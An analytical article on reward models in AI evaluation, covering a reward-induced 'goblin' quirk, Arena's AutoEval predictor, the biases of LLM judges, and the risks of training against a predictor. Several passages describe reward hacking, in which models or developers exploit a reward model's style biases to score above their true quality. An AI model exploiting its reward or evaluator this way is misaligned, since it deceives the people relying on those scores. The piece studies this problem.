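Testing on single answers might not have revealed a fault, whatever the signal was. OpenAI concedes that one "little goblin" could be charming. If 55% of readers preferred the version of an answer with a goblin in it, a reward model that always chose that version would agree with the majority on every pair. It would also train an assistant to mention goblins in every answer, which hardly anyone wants. A scalar reward model scores one answer at a time, so it cannot penalise a phrase for appearing in the previous fifty answers.

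The case shows that a narrow reward can change a model's style well beyond the setting where the reward applies. It does not show how often this happens, because goblins are unusually easy to notice and count. A gradual drift towards shorter paragraphs or more confident phrasing could have the same cause and go unnoticed.

### AutoEval and Arena's rankings

Arena uses a reward model to measure language models. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a new language model needs at least 1,000 votes before it joins the leaderboard, and collecting them can take days. AutoEval, which Arena introduced in July 2026, produces a provisional score in under an hour.

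Arena trained a scalar reward model on millions of its users' votes. To rate a new language model, AutoEval takes a real prompt with two answers from the live site and replaces one of them with the new model's answer. The reward model scores both answers, and AutoEval converts the difference into the probability that the new model's answer would win, as in the Bradley-Terry model. A 73% chance of winning counts as 0.73 of a vote. Arena then combines these fractional votes with human votes on other models and calculates the ranking in its usual way.

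To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released later. The ranking correlation with the live scores exceeded 0.98. Across more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better of two over 90% of the time when their live scores differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15. A 10-point gap is small, since voters prefer the better model only about 51.4% of the time.

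But many of the comparisons that developers care about are closer still. IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the mid-October scores on Arena's text leaderboard. The models ranked second to tenth were within 13 points of one another, and only 2 of the 36 pairs among them differed by more than 10. A correlation across 40 models of widely varying strength can be nearly perfect even if the order at the top is unreliable.

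Arena doesn't report what share of individual votes its reward model predicts correctly. It reports only an "8–10%" improvement over LLM judges such as GPT-5, and doesn't say whether this means percentage points. The model's accuracy is very probably far below 98%, since none of the public reward models in Skywork's comparison matched even 80% of Arena votes.

### How errors on single pairs cancel out

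Suppose voters prefer model A's answer to model B's on 55% of prompts, and a reward model predicts each vote correctly 70% of the time, whichever model won. It will then assign A a share of

0.55 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.52

of the votes. In general, for a true share w and an accuracy a, the predicted share is

0.5 + (2a − 1)(w − 0.5)

An accuracy of 70% shrinks A's measured lead to two-fifths of its true size but leaves A ahead. With enough prompts, this smaller lead can still be detected reliably.

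Now suppose that B puts a cheerful opening on every answer and that the reward model overvalues cheerful openings. It predicts 81% of the votes that B won but only 61% of those that A won. Its overall accuracy is still 0.55 × 0.61 + 0.45 × 0.81 = 70%, yet it assigns A only

0.55 × 0.61 + 0.45 × 0.19 = 0.42

of the votes, and B comes out ahead. The table gives the approximate chance of ranking A above B.

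| Pairs scored | Human votes | Reward model with random errors | Reward model that overvalues B's style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% | 66% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 90% | Almost 0% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |

Pairwise accuracy alone can't distinguish two reward models that both match 70% of votes, even though more data corrects the first and makes the second more consistently wrong.

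In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, five LLM judges compared 4,000 pairs of answers from nine language models. Arena users had already voted on these pairs. The last column of the table shows how many of the 23 pairs of models with a clear voter preference each judge reliably put in the voters' order with at most 100 verdicts.

| Judge | Agreement with single votes (kappa) | Agreement with voters' ranking (Kendall's) | Model pairs ordered correctly |
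|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 |

The top two judges agreed with individual votes only slightly more often than Sonnet and Opus did, but their rankings were much closer to the voters'. All five judges were biased towards particular developers. Luna, which ran with its reasoning turned off, gave Anthropic's models a win rate about 25 points higher than voters did. Voters had put those models in the last three places, so the bias badly distorted Luna's ranking.

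The best rankings came from biased judges. Flash-Lite, a Google model, rated Google's models about 16 points higher than voters did and Anthropic's 11 points lower. But voters had ranked Google's two models first and fourth, so Flash-Lite mostly exaggerated the order they had chosen. This probably helps explain why *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* found that Flash-Lite needed fewer verdicts than people to order some pairs correctly. The same bias would make a leaderboard less accurate if Google's models deserved to come last.

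Human votes contain errors of this kind too. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in May 2026 Arena began counting votes from chats that turn into a comparison partway through. Voters favoured the answer on the left, a bias that would largely cancel out if every model appeared on each side equally often. They also favoured models from the organisation whose model had written the earlier answers in the chat. More votes would not remove this advantage if some organisations' models supply those answers more often. Arena added both effects to its regression.

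AutoEval's test is good evidence that its errors did not strongly favour particular models among those released after April 2026. This result may not carry over to scorers that were not trained on the relevant audience's votes. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which covers marketing ideas, found that LLM judges' rankings typically had a correlation of 0.35 or less with those of human panels. In search, *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found that LLM judges favoured systems built on language models strongly enough to reverse their order relative to other systems.

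### Training against the predictor

Laboratories have good reason to try to rank highly on Arena. LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use its evaluations to improve their models for user preferences. Arena also lets developers test several unreleased variants privately and shares conversation data from those tests with them.

Even choosing among variants can exploit a predictor's errors. Suppose a laboratory has ten equally good variants, and AutoEval's error for each has a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest-scoring variant will appear, on average, 7.7 points better than it is. If the errors come from differences in style, they will recur on fresh prompts, so running AutoEval again won't expose them.

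Training against AutoEval could lead to overoptimization. Arena's correlation of 0.98 comes from models released before AutoEval launched, so it doesn't show how well AutoEval would rank models trained to score highly on it. The correlation also doesn't show that the reward model would be good to train on, since a reward model that ranked language models almost exactly as voters did brought no improvement in Frick and colleagues' training experiment.

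Models trained on Arena's votes can nevertheless win more votes there. In October 2026 Arena reported that it had trained image generators on 5 million votes, combined with rewards for meeting explicit criteria, and that one of them, FLUX.2-dev, had reached second place on its live leaderboard. People cast the live votes, so an error in a reward model can't fully explain the result. But the training votes and the final ranking came from the same site, much as OpenAI used thumbs-up clicks for both training and testing. Neither set of votes will show whether users who like a style at first tire of it within a month.

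Arena labels its AutoEval scores and updates them once it has enough human votes. It could also publish the difference between the AutoEval and human-vote scores for each developer. A developer whose models repeatedly scored higher with AutoEval than with voters would probably be exploiting the reward model, deliberately or not. Detecting a style that people like when they vote but later tire of would require following the same people through weeks of use.
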